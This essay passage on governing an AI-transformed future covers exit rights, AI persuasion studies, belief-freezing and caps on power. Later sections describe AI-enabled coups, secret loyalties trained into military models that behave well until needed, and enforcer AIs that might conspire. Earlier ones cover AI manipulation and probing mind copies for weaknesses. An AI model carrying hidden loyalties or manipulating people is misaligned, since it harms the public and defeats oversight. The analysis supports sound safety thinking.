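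Kukathas thinks even Nozick's minimal state would do too much. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he objects that its taxes could ruin communities that produce little surplus, and that securing exit would require the state to make a series of further decisions. He concludes that anarchy would protect the framework better.

The main reply, from the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), is that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. Girls in patriarchal groups may get less schooling than their brothers, marry young, and learn from childhood that obedience is a virtue. By the time such a woman wants to leave, she may have four children and no way to earn a living. Okin also criticised Ultra-Orthodox schools in Israel where boys learn almost no secular subjects beyond elementary arithmetic. A boy there with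 no aptitude for religious study has a legal right to leave but little preparation for any other life.

A reply to Okin in Boston Review agrees that exit is crucial but says it will not be enough for girls raised to accept subordination. *Engaging the Limits of a Right to Cultural Identity* (2017) tries to make the problem more precise by defining a condition of being unable to leave, which would limit the rights a group can claim for its culture.

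It is hard to decide who meets that condition. *Varied Moral World* (Parekh) describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents that school would not corrupt them. Many French feminists saw the headscarves only as subordination. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath 2010) discusses the removal of children from a religious sect's compound, against the stated wishes of some of the women there. Officials who rescue people against their stated wishes may do them serious harm, and prosecuting a woman's relatives can leave her poorer and more alone.

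Okin seems correct that a community has little reason to treat its members well if few of them can use their right to leave. Kukathas's stronger argument is that outsiders would need power to change this, and would need more of it for each thing they tried to guarantee.

### What a leaver needs

To use a right to leave, a person first has to know that alternatives exist. Nozick expects some communities to keep their members ignorant. To prevent this, Alexander's central government, UniGov, sends a teacher to every child on every island to describe the other communities and give directions to the nearest UniGov office. But Alexander also lets each community block any outside media it dislikes, so the class has to be an exception to a rule that UniGov otherwise defends.

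She also needs a way to travel. UniGov flies her out for free and promises to destroy any city that tries to stop her.

A person who leaves needs somewhere that will admit her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats a right to exclude alongside the right to exit, and these rights conflict if every community excludes the same person. Alexander's solution is a neutral capital that must admit anyone. The capital has to be a reasonably good place to live, because few rulers would worry if people threatened to move to a squalid camp.

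A person who leaves a community should not have to forfeit everything she owns. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two Hutterites whose colony had expelled them sued for a share of its communal assets. The Supreme Court of Canada refused, so they could take away nothing from a lifetime of work. But a rule that gave departing members a share could destroy a commune. If a hundred members jointly own a $10 million farm and thirty leave with equal shares, the other seventy must find $3 million, perhaps by selling land they need.

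Sometimes the person leaving owes the community. Nozick asks about a member whose community paid for her training because she promised to use it there. Alexander considers taxing people who leave after an expensive education and giving the money to their old community. But he notes that a lesbian who fled a conservative Christian island would then be paying the people who oppressed her, so he suggests sending the tax to UniGov instead. Nozick would settle some of these questions by contract. For example, a community could agree, when members join, to compensate them if it later changes its character, and they could use the money to leave.

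Children have not signed a contract, so they need separate rules. Nozick says somebody must make sure they know the range of alternatives, but he sees why parents might object to lessons about a sexually free community a hundred miles away. He offers no solution. Alexander wants "some pretty strict laws on child-rearing" as well as the compulsory class.

### Three hard cases

The table applies these conditions to a settlement light-years from its neighbours, a digital mind whose owner controls its hardware, and a person whose makers designed her never to want to leave.

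| Condition | Distant settlement | Digital mind | Person designed to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of alternatives | News is years old | The owner can filter everything it learns | She can know them all and still stay |
| Means to travel | A ship, or a transmitter for digital people | A data connection that the owner can cut | She never uses her ticket |
| Somewhere to go | The offer may lapse on the way | Somebody must supply a computer | Nobody needs to admit her |
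| No forfeiture | Most property stays behind | The owner may claim the mind itself as property | She never asks for her share |
| Rules for children | Only local officials can enforce them | The rules must cover new copies | Her designers have done the work of upbringing |

Suppose the distant settlement's nearest neighbour is ten light-years away. A dissident who asks for refuge there waits twenty years for an answer. If her ship travels at a tenth of the speed of light, the journey then takes another century. If she leaves without asking, the news she based her choice on will be 110 years old when she arrives.

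The practical way to make a right to leave real is to keep a refuge inside every settled system. Somebody local must run and protect it, and the obvious candidate is the nightwatchman that Forethought proposes for each system. But its code contains no right to leave, and protecting that right would mean checking homes and schools as well as factories. This would be a major addition, since Forethought supports the scheme only if enforcement stays narrow.

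A digital mind could move to another computer in seconds, but its owner can delete its request to leave, pause it before it makes one, or restore a backup from before it wanted to go. An inspector would have to interview the mind in private and compare its memories with independent records. The visits would also have to be frequent, because a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience a thousand years between annual visits.

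If the mind sends a copy of itself elsewhere and the owner keeps the original, the original is still held. Every copy therefore needs its own right to leave, and the inspector must audit the owner's computers to find them all. A company that spent heavily to build the mind will want compensation. The authority would have to cap that claim, or the company could demand more than any mind could repay.

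Every condition for a real right to leave can be met and still not protect a person who was designed to want to stay. Nozick saw this problem in his thought experiment, where a creator could imagine people who most want to live in her world even though they are "abject slaves", so no other world could attract them. He rules this out by forbidding creators to describe anyone in a way that they know will produce that desire. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, warns that future states could manufacture such members. If Nozick's restriction were a law, enforcing it would require proof of what a designer knew, which would give designers a reason to avoid finding out whether their designs produce that desire.

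A better test might be whether her wish to stay would weaken if the community treated her badly. Most parents raise their children to love home, and most of those children would still leave if somebody beat them every day. If she would stay through anything, her right to leave gives the community no reason to treat her well. But an inspector could not decently test this by tormenting a copy of her, and would have to find the answer in her design, which nobody can yet do reliably. Her protection would have to come from a rule about which minds anyone may create, as it would for AIs engineered to consent to their work. Skilful persuasion could make people whom nobody designed similarly willing to stay through mistreatment.

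### Is exit still a thin guarantee?

Alexander says UniGov does "very very little" apart from its work with children and taxes, but those are large exceptions. A common authority that makes exit real must run schools and a refuge, judge property disputes, and raise the money for all of it. In the harder cases it must also inspect private computers and license the creation of minds. *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star* criticizes Alexander's essay for assuming a government able to solve every problem that comes up.

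The guarantee is thin in that it sets no rules for what adults believe or how they live. But it demands a lot about upbringing, which makes it less robust, because a group that exists to hand down a way of life may let its members leave and still refuse an outside teacher. Drafters could ask for less: a free ticket out, a refuge that must admit everyone, and a regular private interview in which each person can ask to leave. Property would then be left to contracts, and most of the curriculum to parents. This smaller guarantee would help a woman whose husband hides her passport more than a boy who has learned only arithmetic.

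Nozick says that the framework "should be fixed as voluntary", but he doubts that anyone can settle its detailed rules in advance. He would also let individuals sign away their own freedom to leave. Even if every adult did so, the framework would begin again when their children came of age. The rules for children are therefore the most important ones to include in a permanent clause.

### Sealed enclaves and a single culture

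A community with open borders may worry about the people and ideas that come in. Ramsahoye sorts possible futures by how well communities preserve their cultures and how easily people and ideas cross their borders.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures preserve themselves | Sealed enclaves | Many cultures, with free movement |
| Cultures lose their identity | Lasting stagnation | A single culture everywhere |

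Enclaves could seal themselves off with AI that screens every incoming message, and in space, distance alone might isolate them for thousands of years. A single culture could instead come to dominate because a superpower imposed it, because its ideas were unusually good at spreading, or because everyone came to share one vision of the good society. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of Ramsahoye's article, calls the choice between these two dangers the symmetry problem. Closed borders and filtered information protect a culture from takeover, but they also trap its members and cut them off from better moral ideas. Aggarwal thinks a tolerable middle exists only if defences can be selective, and says nobody yet knows whether they can be.

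It seems a community could turn away missionaries, broadcasts and immigrants while letting any member leave, as long as its members learned enough about the outside to make a choice. But a floor that guarantees exit cannot also guarantee that any particular culture will survive, because departures alone can end one. A culture that loses a net 20 per cent of each generation falls to about a tenth of its size in ten generations. Nozick would accept a culture ending this way, since he allows a single pattern to prevail if everyone freely chooses it. Ramsahoye would count it as a loss even if the surviving culture were a utopia, because other values would go unrealised.

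Ramsahoye wants a democratic world federation to protect people's freedom to leave and join communities, help dissatisfied groups found new ones, and contain cultures that try to take over the rest. The federation could intervene nonviolently against regimes that trap their people. But it might itself spread a single culture. Its teachers would reach every child and its capital would take in every refugee, so even communities that blocked each other's broadcasts would raise their children on the same official account of the world.

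## Can minds be protected from superhuman persuasion without freezing opinion?

Schools change opinions slowly, and parents can see what their children are taught. A superintelligent AI might change anyone's mind in an afternoon. That would undermine the other clauses, because the AI could persuade people to willingly sell their shares, stay in a cruel community or vote for a dictator. But a clause that stopped AI from changing minds at all would leave people stuck with their present mistakes, so its drafters have to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion.

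### What counts as manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind's Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call persuasion rational if it supplies relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the listener to think them over. They say manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason.

Suppose an AI is trying to persuade a town to approve a dam. It has 200 relevant facts, half for the dam and half against, and tells each resident thirty of the favourable ones. Everything it says is true, and the residents think about the reasons it offers, so it doesn't seem to bypass anyone's reason. Yet each resident may reach a conclusion that the other 170 facts would overturn. Hearing thirty facts in ten minutes might overwhelm a resident's judgement, but a good lecture might do the same.

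A rival account, described in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator regards as a mistake. By this definition, the AI is not manipulating the town if it sincerely favours the dam, and no sincere fanatic is a manipulator either. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) adds that most people doubt AI systems have intentions, so an AI might manipulate people without anyone meaning it to. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects the trickery account, arguing that it fails in the cases that matter most.

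Other philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives examples such as constant nagging and a threat to withdraw friendship. Under this definition, an AI companion manipulates a lonely man when it truthfully tells him it will stop talking to him unless he votes for the dam. The calm AI with its thirty facts is not manipulative, but an AI that keeps insisting, correctly, that an old dam is about to burst might be.

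A more useful question may be whether the AI could have been just as convincing on the other side. If it could have talked the same residents out of the dam, the fact that it convinced them is no evidence that the dam is a good idea. Current AI systems can already do something close to this. In an experiment on universal basic income, one conversation with a chatbot moved supporters of the policy against it and opponents towards it.

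### Experiments on present systems

The largest study suggests that AI can persuade without lying. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) describes experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models had instructions to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after conversations that averaged nine minutes. On average, the AI moved opinions 9.4 points further than a control condition did. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training produced an estimated shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

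The most effective technique was to supply a lot of facts. The most persuasive combinations were less accurate than average, and about 30 per cent of their claims were wrong. But when the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making so many claims, and a rule that AI must tell the truth would probably leave most of its persuasive power intact.

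A list of forbidden tactics might not help much either. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. When told to use tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear, the model used at least one in 30 per cent of its replies about public policy, compared with 9 per cent when it was given only a hidden goal. Both versions changed more opinions about policy than one-sided information cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. On health supplements, the version told to use the tactics did reverse more opinions, so the tactics sometimes matter.

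Many people also fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each individual. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes short debates in which 900 people argued against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponents, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that they would agree with it more after the debate were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it had no significant advantage over humans. The paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that result because of a calculation error. In the much larger *Levers* experiments, personal tailoring added less than half a point.

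AI can now out-persuade skilled humans in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and gave them paid preparation and cash prizes. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, it raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence in the pound, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. The effects on opinion faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect on donations disappeared.

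Persuasion may change what people do without changing what they think. In two experiments with 14,779 people, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026) found that AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so an inspector who looked only for changed opinions could miss much of AI's influence.

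Outside experiments, people seldom spend ten minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After a month, some of the chatbots began to argue against their users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten of these users never saw the policy mentioned, although the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about economics. The others mostly saw a sentence or two about it. Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

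These results are reassuring about chatbots that slip in an occasional remark, but we cannot tell from them how persuasive a superintelligence would be. In the *Levers* experiments, training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. At that rate, adding 40 points would take 25 tenfold increases, so size alone looks fairly harmless. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, and a superintelligence could invent untried methods. It could also spend years with a person and control most of what she hears. There may be a psychological limit to how far anyone's opinions will move, but we cannot find it by experimenting with weaker persuaders.

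Digital minds face a further danger because, unlike humans, they can be copied and restarted. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone with exact copies of a mind could use them to search for its weaknesses. An attacker could try 10,000 approaches on 10,000 copies, find one that worked, and use it on every other copy.

### Safeguards for minds

Bostrom and Shulman suggest giving people guardian AIs to help them judge what more powerful systems tell them. In the town with the dam, a guardian could supply some of the 170 missing facts, which would improve a resident's judgement more than blocking the conversation would. It could also tell her whose interests the other AI served. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that labelling a message as AI-written has not made it less persuasive. Suspicion of bias seems to work better, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models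 reduces persuasive abilities*.

The guardian AI would have to be about as capable as the systems it guards against, and its owner would listen to it all day, so it would be in the best position to manipulate her. Few people could check its honesty themselves, but Bostrom and Shulman suggest that each person could rely on some authority able to do so. If AIs checked by rival authorities all agreed, people would have good reason to believe them. This should work better for facts about dams than for religion, where believers who disliked the answer might demand an AI that agreed with them.

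Restricted interfaces would limit how powerful systems can communicate with people. The debating experiments tested this idea by holding the AI to human length and speed. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limit, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points to just under ten, and it only matched debaters who had trained against it. The limit also made the conversations less useful, since people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. It works because present AI relies on volume, whereas a superintelligence might need only fifty well-chosen words to persuade someone.

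Governments could also delay the release of extremely persuasive systems until better defences exist. The delay would have to cover more than the largest companies. In the *Levers* experiments, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o once a second model chose the best of its possible replies. A delay is sensible as a temporary rule, but it would be a weak permanent guarantee, partly because whoever built the restricted system would still have it.

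Other safeguards concern direct changes to the mind, which implants, drugs or software might one day make precisely. Bostrom and Shulman want stricter standards of informed consent and restrictions on some kinds of change. They worry that a person might fail to foresee a drawback, and that her new motives would then make her unwilling to reverse the change. Employers, religious authorities or relatives might also press people to adopt extreme loyalty to a cause. A signed consent form would do little about either problem, but a waiting period, a private interview and a trial that ended automatically would help more.

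Bostrom and Shulman would give an earlier saved state of a digital mind a veto over changes to it. This avoids relying on the modified person, who will naturally approve of her new motives. But the drafters would have to decide which saved state gets the veto. Giving it permanently to a copy made at twenty would prevent anyone from outgrowing the opinions she held at that age. If it always went to last month's copy, a hundred small changes could turn her into someone the original would have rejected with horror.

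Ordinary growth also happens in small steps, so it seems best to limit the veto to direct edits and leave people free to change through argument and experience. But a superhuman argument might change minds as reliably as a direct edit, and this rule would permit it.

### What existing law covers

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some subliminal and manipulative techniques. It covers techniques that distort behaviour as well as those intended to, so it can apply to systems that may have no intentions. But the ban applies only where significant harm results or is likely. An AI that moved a million voters by ten points on a planning question might not significantly harm any of them, even if the town built a bad dam as a result. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds.

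Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that devices extract from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete data that the company's headset had recorded from a former senator's brain. Such a rule would help against intrusive implants and scanners, but not against an AI that persuades people only by talking to them.

Neither law would stop the AI with the thirty true facts, and a law that did would also catch most lawyers and campaigners. Courts tolerate one-sided lawyers because the other side has a lawyer too. This suggests that a floor should guarantee everyone a capable and independent guardian AI, and prohibit only lies, threats and changes to the mind without consent.

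### The believer who asks to stay faithful

Readers of *AI 2040* discussed a case in which a person chooses to freeze her own beliefs. A believer tells her completely loyal AI to keep her faithful to her religion forever. The AI might screen everything she reads, argue her out of each doubt, or eventually edit her mind so that she cannot doubt. One participant expected this to be rare, because few people are both that orthodox and that calculating. The critic who had raised the case replied that it takes no calculation, because among billions of believers somebody will ask as soon as an AI can do it, and others will follow to prove that they are just as devout.

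MacAskill makes a similar prediction in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* and extends it beyond religion. A political extremist might make his loyalty irrevocable to show how deep it is, and communities might expect their members to adopt an unshakeable horror of views they consider racist or communist. Some of the new preferences would be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep that wish.

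The best argument for forbidding such changes is that nobody reverses them. If 1 per cent of a congregation's remaining open-minded members made the change each year, half of the original group would have made it within seventy years, and those who refused would look less and less devout. A woman who made the change at thirty would also be deciding for herself at the age of three million, and she would have removed her only means of finding out that she was wrong. If she had great wealth or political power, others would have to live with her mistake for as long as she did.

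The case for letting people make their own convictions permanent rests on freedom of conscience. A believer may dread losing her faith above all else, much as someone else might dread becoming an addict. Bostrom and Shulman list protecting higher ideals from temptation among the benefits of modifying one's own mind. It is also hard to say which fixed convictions are objectionable. Many people would gladly make themselves incapable of torture. A floor that allowed this but forbade a permanent belief in God would not be neutral on religion. A society that had just made its own ban on torture permanent would also find it hard to justify requiring individuals to stay open-minded.

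A believer who wants to make her faith immune to doubt could be allowed to do so once she understood what she was giving up. The advantage of this rule is that nobody has to judge which beliefs deserve to last. One participant in the discussion suggested something similar, and another thought an AI should warn people whenever they would certainly wish later that it had. The second test fails here, because a believer who cannot doubt will never wish she had been warned. The AI would have to work out what she would have wished if she had stayed able to change her mind. Informing her is also difficult, because a fair account of what she is giving up includes the strongest arguments against her religion, and hearing them from a superintelligence might destroy the faith she wanted to protect.

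A better rule would permit almost any commitment to a belief, as long as the commitment expired. A believer could ask an AI to keep her faithful for ten years. The AI would then restore her ability to doubt, stop screening what she read and arrange a private conversation with someone outside her community. After that, she could renew the arrangement, as often as she liked. The expiry has to cover screening as well as edits to her mind, because an AI that screens her reading may remove everything that would make her want to switch it off.

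Some believers would still object that a single week of doubt could cost them their salvation, so this rule is less robust than a ban on changing people's minds by force. It would also be hard to enforce against people who run AI on their own computers. Children need a stricter rule, because a child whose parents made her faith unchangeable would never have chosen it. The same applies to new minds whose designers build in a creed.

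## Can a cap on any one actor's power be defined and enforced?

A dictator who had made his convictions unchangeable would threaten other people only if he could impose those convictions on them. Nearly every ruler so far has needed help from people who might refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet president and sent tanks into the capital, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of AI-controlled drones would have attacked unless somebody had designed it to refuse.

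*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A president could order that military AI obey him instead of the state. An engineer could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later buys. Or the leaders of an AI company could keep for themselves the only systems good enough to plan a coup, break into an enemy's computers or design new weapons. MacAskill summarises the report in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*.

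A law that AI must refuse to help with coups might stop the president, but not an engineer who has made a model secretly loyal to him, because the model would behave well until he needed it. The report therefore also recommends thorough testing, and security strict enough to limit what even senior executives can do with a model. Testing may miss a well-hidden loyalty, but buying military AI from several companies would still help, because one corrupted model would control only part of the army. The remedies for a company hoarding its best systems are disclosure to outsiders and oversight by more than one branch of government.

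### Why a cap must act on growth

An actor can also come to dominate without a coup, just by growing faster than everyone else. Suppose one company or country has 5 per cent of the world's resources and grows by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 10 per cent. After the first year it has 5.9 per cent, too small a rise to cause alarm. It passes 20 per cent in the tenth year and half in the eighteenth, and after 31 years it has 90 per cent.

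A cap of 20 per cent would therefore take effect only about eight years before the actor owned more than everyone else combined. Holding the actor at the cap would also be hard. In the first year its share would rise from 20 to 22.8 per cent, and to return to the cap it would have to hand over about an eighth of everything it owned, or more than half of that year's gains. It would have to do the same every year. Starting earlier would be easier, for instance by taxing away part of the actor's growth advantage once its share passed 10 per cent.

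These growth rates may be too low. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive" growth as more than 30 per cent a year in the world economy. According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* considers a decade in which the United States grows by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, which would increase the ratio of the American economy to China's ninefold. The scenario's remedy is to confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

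Growth might also speed up as an economy gets larger, because a country with AGI can turn its output into more workers. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models this by making an economy's growth rate proportional to its size. In this model, if two blocs start with 60 and 40 per cent of output and do not trade, the smaller bloc's output has only tripled by the time the larger bloc's approaches infinity. Real growth would hit physical limits first, but an initial lead would still become enormous, even if both blocs had the same technology.

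In this model, a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, because otherwise the other countries can trade with one another and form a larger economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent.

A single company would have to grow much more. Forethought supposes that a company acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots while it has a monopoly on the best AI. To overtake the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion of physical capital within nine months, the company would have to double its own physical capital every month. Forethought considers this unlikely but plausible. If it happened, annual inspections could miss it entirely.

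### What to measure

A cap needs a quantity to measure and a rule about who counts as one actor. The table compares five possible quantities.

| Measure | Easiest way to evade a cap | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Hidden chips, ordinary consumer hardware, more efficient software | Chip sales, large data centres and their electricity use |
| Wealth | Splitting it among relatives, trusts and foundations | Registered property and shares, but often not who controls them |
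| Energy | Building in space, or doing more with each watt | Power stations and the heat that large installations give off |
| Military force | Civilian factories and robots that can switch to war, or allied armies | Large weapons and bases, but not whom an AI obeys |
| Votes | Copies, or voters who take instructions | The count, but not who gave the instructions |

Computing power is a good measure of an actor's power for now, because only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. In *AI 2040*, American and Chinese inspectors trace existing chips through customer records and move them to data centres that both sides audit. Astral Codex Ten reports that the planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of the chips. They estimate that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

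That margin shrinks as technology improves. If better software let someone train a dangerous AI on the hardware of an ordinary university, inspectors could no longer find every project. Someone might also evade inspectors by stockpiling consumer electronics. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* considers a production boom that would let one buyer quietly collect the equivalent of 5 to 10 per cent of all the consumer hardware of 2026. The *AI 2040* plan would respond with tradable permits for consumer chips, or with redesigned chips that can't be used to train AI.

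Wealth is a poorer measure, partly because the same sum can buy very different amounts of power. A billion dollars in government bonds gives its owner much less influence than a billion-dollar controlling stake in the only factory that makes some essential part. Wealth is also easy to divide. A founder could give his shares to ten foundations whose trustees always follow his advice. American securities law partly addresses this by counting investors who act together as one when they pass 5 per cent of a listed company's shares. But investigators have to prove that the investors acted together, which will be hard if ten AIs reach the same decision without exchanging a message.

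Energy is harder to hide, because satellites can see power stations, and even in the outer solar system a large installation would give off heat that infrared telescopes might detect. MacAskill suggests in *How to Make the Future Better* that countries could agree to limit how many power stations or chips they build each year. An energy cap would also cover factories and robots, which a cap on chips would miss. But a cap low enough to restrain a weapons laboratory might also leave too little energy for harmless uses, such as heating greenhouses.

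Military force is closest to what a cap is meant to prevent, but a factory that makes delivery drones could switch to armed ones within weeks. Votes are the easiest to count but perhaps the least informative, since a cap on votes would not restrain an actor whose army ignores the result. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to any AI designed to carry out one person's wishes, because its vote would duplicate that person's. To apply the rule, officials would have to determine whose wishes each AI serves, which would be hard if an AI's loyalties were secret.

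No measure of power deals well with alliances. Under a 20 per cent cap, four allies with 15 per cent each would all comply and together hold 60 per cent. Treating every alliance as one actor would stop small countries from uniting against a large one. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, but a shared ideology, or a commitment that AI made binding, could reassure them. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output and restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

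It seems best to measure an actor's power in several ways at once, because what is hidden from one measure often shows up in another. A company can hide who owns its chips, for example, but it still needs electricity to run them. Every number in the clause would still need revision as technology changed.

### Standard Oil and the limits of antitrust

Goldstein and Salib doubt that early advantages last long enough to need special treatment. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained huge leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can make best use of them. An owner who hoards something scarce gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute, and other people can also think of new ways to use it. If a company still has too much power, a democracy can break it up. Goldstein and Salib add that splitting ownership into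 tiny pieces slows growth because anyone with a large project must then bargain with many owners, which is a good reason not to set a cap very low.

Antitrust law and trade can end a monopoly and still leave its owner as rich as before. Standard Oil refined about 90 per cent of American oil around 1880, but only about 65 per cent by the time the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, partly because rivals had found oil in Texas. The break-up did not make Rockefeller poorer, because shareholders received stock in all 34 successor companies, and that stock soon rose in value. Trade has a similar limitation, since someone who sells an oilfield gets its price in return.

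Standard Oil also could not stop competitors from drilling in Texas, and it had no army it could use to defy the Supreme Court. A company with a monopoly on the best AI might have neither weakness. It would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality, including most of the researchers who could invent a substitute for its products. If its machines were stronger than the government's, the government could not enforce a court order against it.

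The best reply on Goldstein and Salib's side is that technology spreads even when someone has a monopoly on it. Japan and China grew quickly by adopting methods invented elsewhere. Forethought treats this as the most serious objection to its own argument. American AI companies, for example, would earn more by helping German factories build robots than by leaving those factories idle, so Germany would gain both the robots and the knowledge of how to make them. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Forethought thinks the government might do so as part of an alliance against authoritarian countries, or after a small group had taken power in a coup.

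A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* predicts that leaks will become much rarer once AI does the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join an all-AI team. Goldstein and Salib suggest that ruling through AI agents could be difficult, because the agents may have their own goals and bargain for a share of the wealth. That would restrain a dictator only if his AIs were not fully obedient, and companies are working hard to make AIs obedient.

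Trust in markets should therefore depend on how quickly rivals catch up. If, after ten years, everyone else in the earlier example also grew by 30 per cent a year, the leader's share would stop rising at about 22 per cent. It would fall only if they then grew faster than the leader. If they took twenty years to catch up, the leader's share would already be more than half.

Space could make even a temporary lead permanent. If one country reached the limits of technology first, others would normally catch up. But if it had already claimed most of the Sun's energy, the others would have almost nothing to power the same technology with. MacAskill worries that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers". Goldstein and Salib are willing to accept such a rule for medium-sized claims, because they expect trade to resolve the remaining problems. A limit on how much any one actor can claim in space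 would be compatible with most of their argument, and it would be easier to enforce before the launches than afterwards.

### Who caps the enforcer?

Whoever enforces a cap needs more power than anyone the cap restrains. Forethought's nightwatchman would have a decisive strategic advantage in every settled star system, which would make it a permanent exception to the cap. On Earth, an exception could arise without anyone planning it. MacAskill argues that the first project to build superintelligence might gradually turn into a world government, because its board would decide whom the AI obeyed and settle whatever the AI's constitution left unclear.

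*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligence whose main task is to keep the peace between countries, and suggests several ways to divide its power. Separate systems could handle separate threats, with one watching for engineered diseases and another for unsafe AI. Or one system could decide what to do, a second could check that the decision was within the rules, and a third could carry it out. The third system would hold the weapons, so this second arrangement protects people only if the weapons cannot work without the second system's approval.

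The essay also considers a Chinese night watchman that oversees the United States and its allies, and an American one that oversees everyone else. Neither country would have to trust its rival's system to protect it from that rival. But if China attacked Taiwan, the American system might try to stop the invasion, and the Chinese system might try to stop the American one. The essay leaves this conflict unresolved, and a dispute between only two equally strong enforcers ends in deadlock or war.

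If there are three enforcers, two can overrule the third. Suppose that three different designs each have a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw. If each design guards a different third of all settled systems, the chance that at least one third is guarded by a flawed design is about 3 per cent. If all three guard every system together, and any two can overpower the third, disaster requires flaws in at least two designs, which has a chance of about 1 in 3,400. This arrangement would ease Forethought's trade-off between using one design, whose bugs would be shared everywhere, and using several, which makes it more likely that at least one is flawed.

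The calculation assumes that the flaws are independent. Designs trained on the same data, or built by engineers who had read the same papers, could easily share a weakness. The enforcers might also conspire, since those guarding the same system would have to communicate. The drafters would also have to cap each enforcer at half of the force, and each enforcer would have to watch how fast the other two were growing.

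Joint control keeps a single system but requires several parties to approve what it does. The night-watchman essay would have the major powers agree on the system's duties and jointly inspect its training for hidden backdoors. Changing its duties or retiring it would require their consensus. The rules should not name those powers, because a charter that mentioned the United States and China could preserve their privileges long after they stopped mattering.

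Joint control protects the partners from each other much better than it protects everyone else from the partners. In *AI 2040*, other countries get a share of the benefits but almost no vote. A critic of the plan objected that the two governments could start with it and later make it more authoritarian. Someone replying for the AI Futures Project accepted the point, but asked whether any rival plan was safer, and said this one would at least put the best AI in the hands of more companies in more countries. That is an advantage over a race with one winner, and it would be greater if some of those other countries could also veto changes to the enforcer.

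Of these arrangements, having several designs controlled by several parties looks the least dangerous, although it is slow and expensive. The permanent part of a clause could then be quite short. It could forbid anyone to command AI forces alone or to build secret loyalties into them, and require that no enforcer be able to defeat the others combined. Limits on chips, energy and claims in space would go in a schedule that the parties revise every few years. The rule about dividing force matters more than the rule about loyalty, because inspectors could not rule out hidden loyalties in the models.

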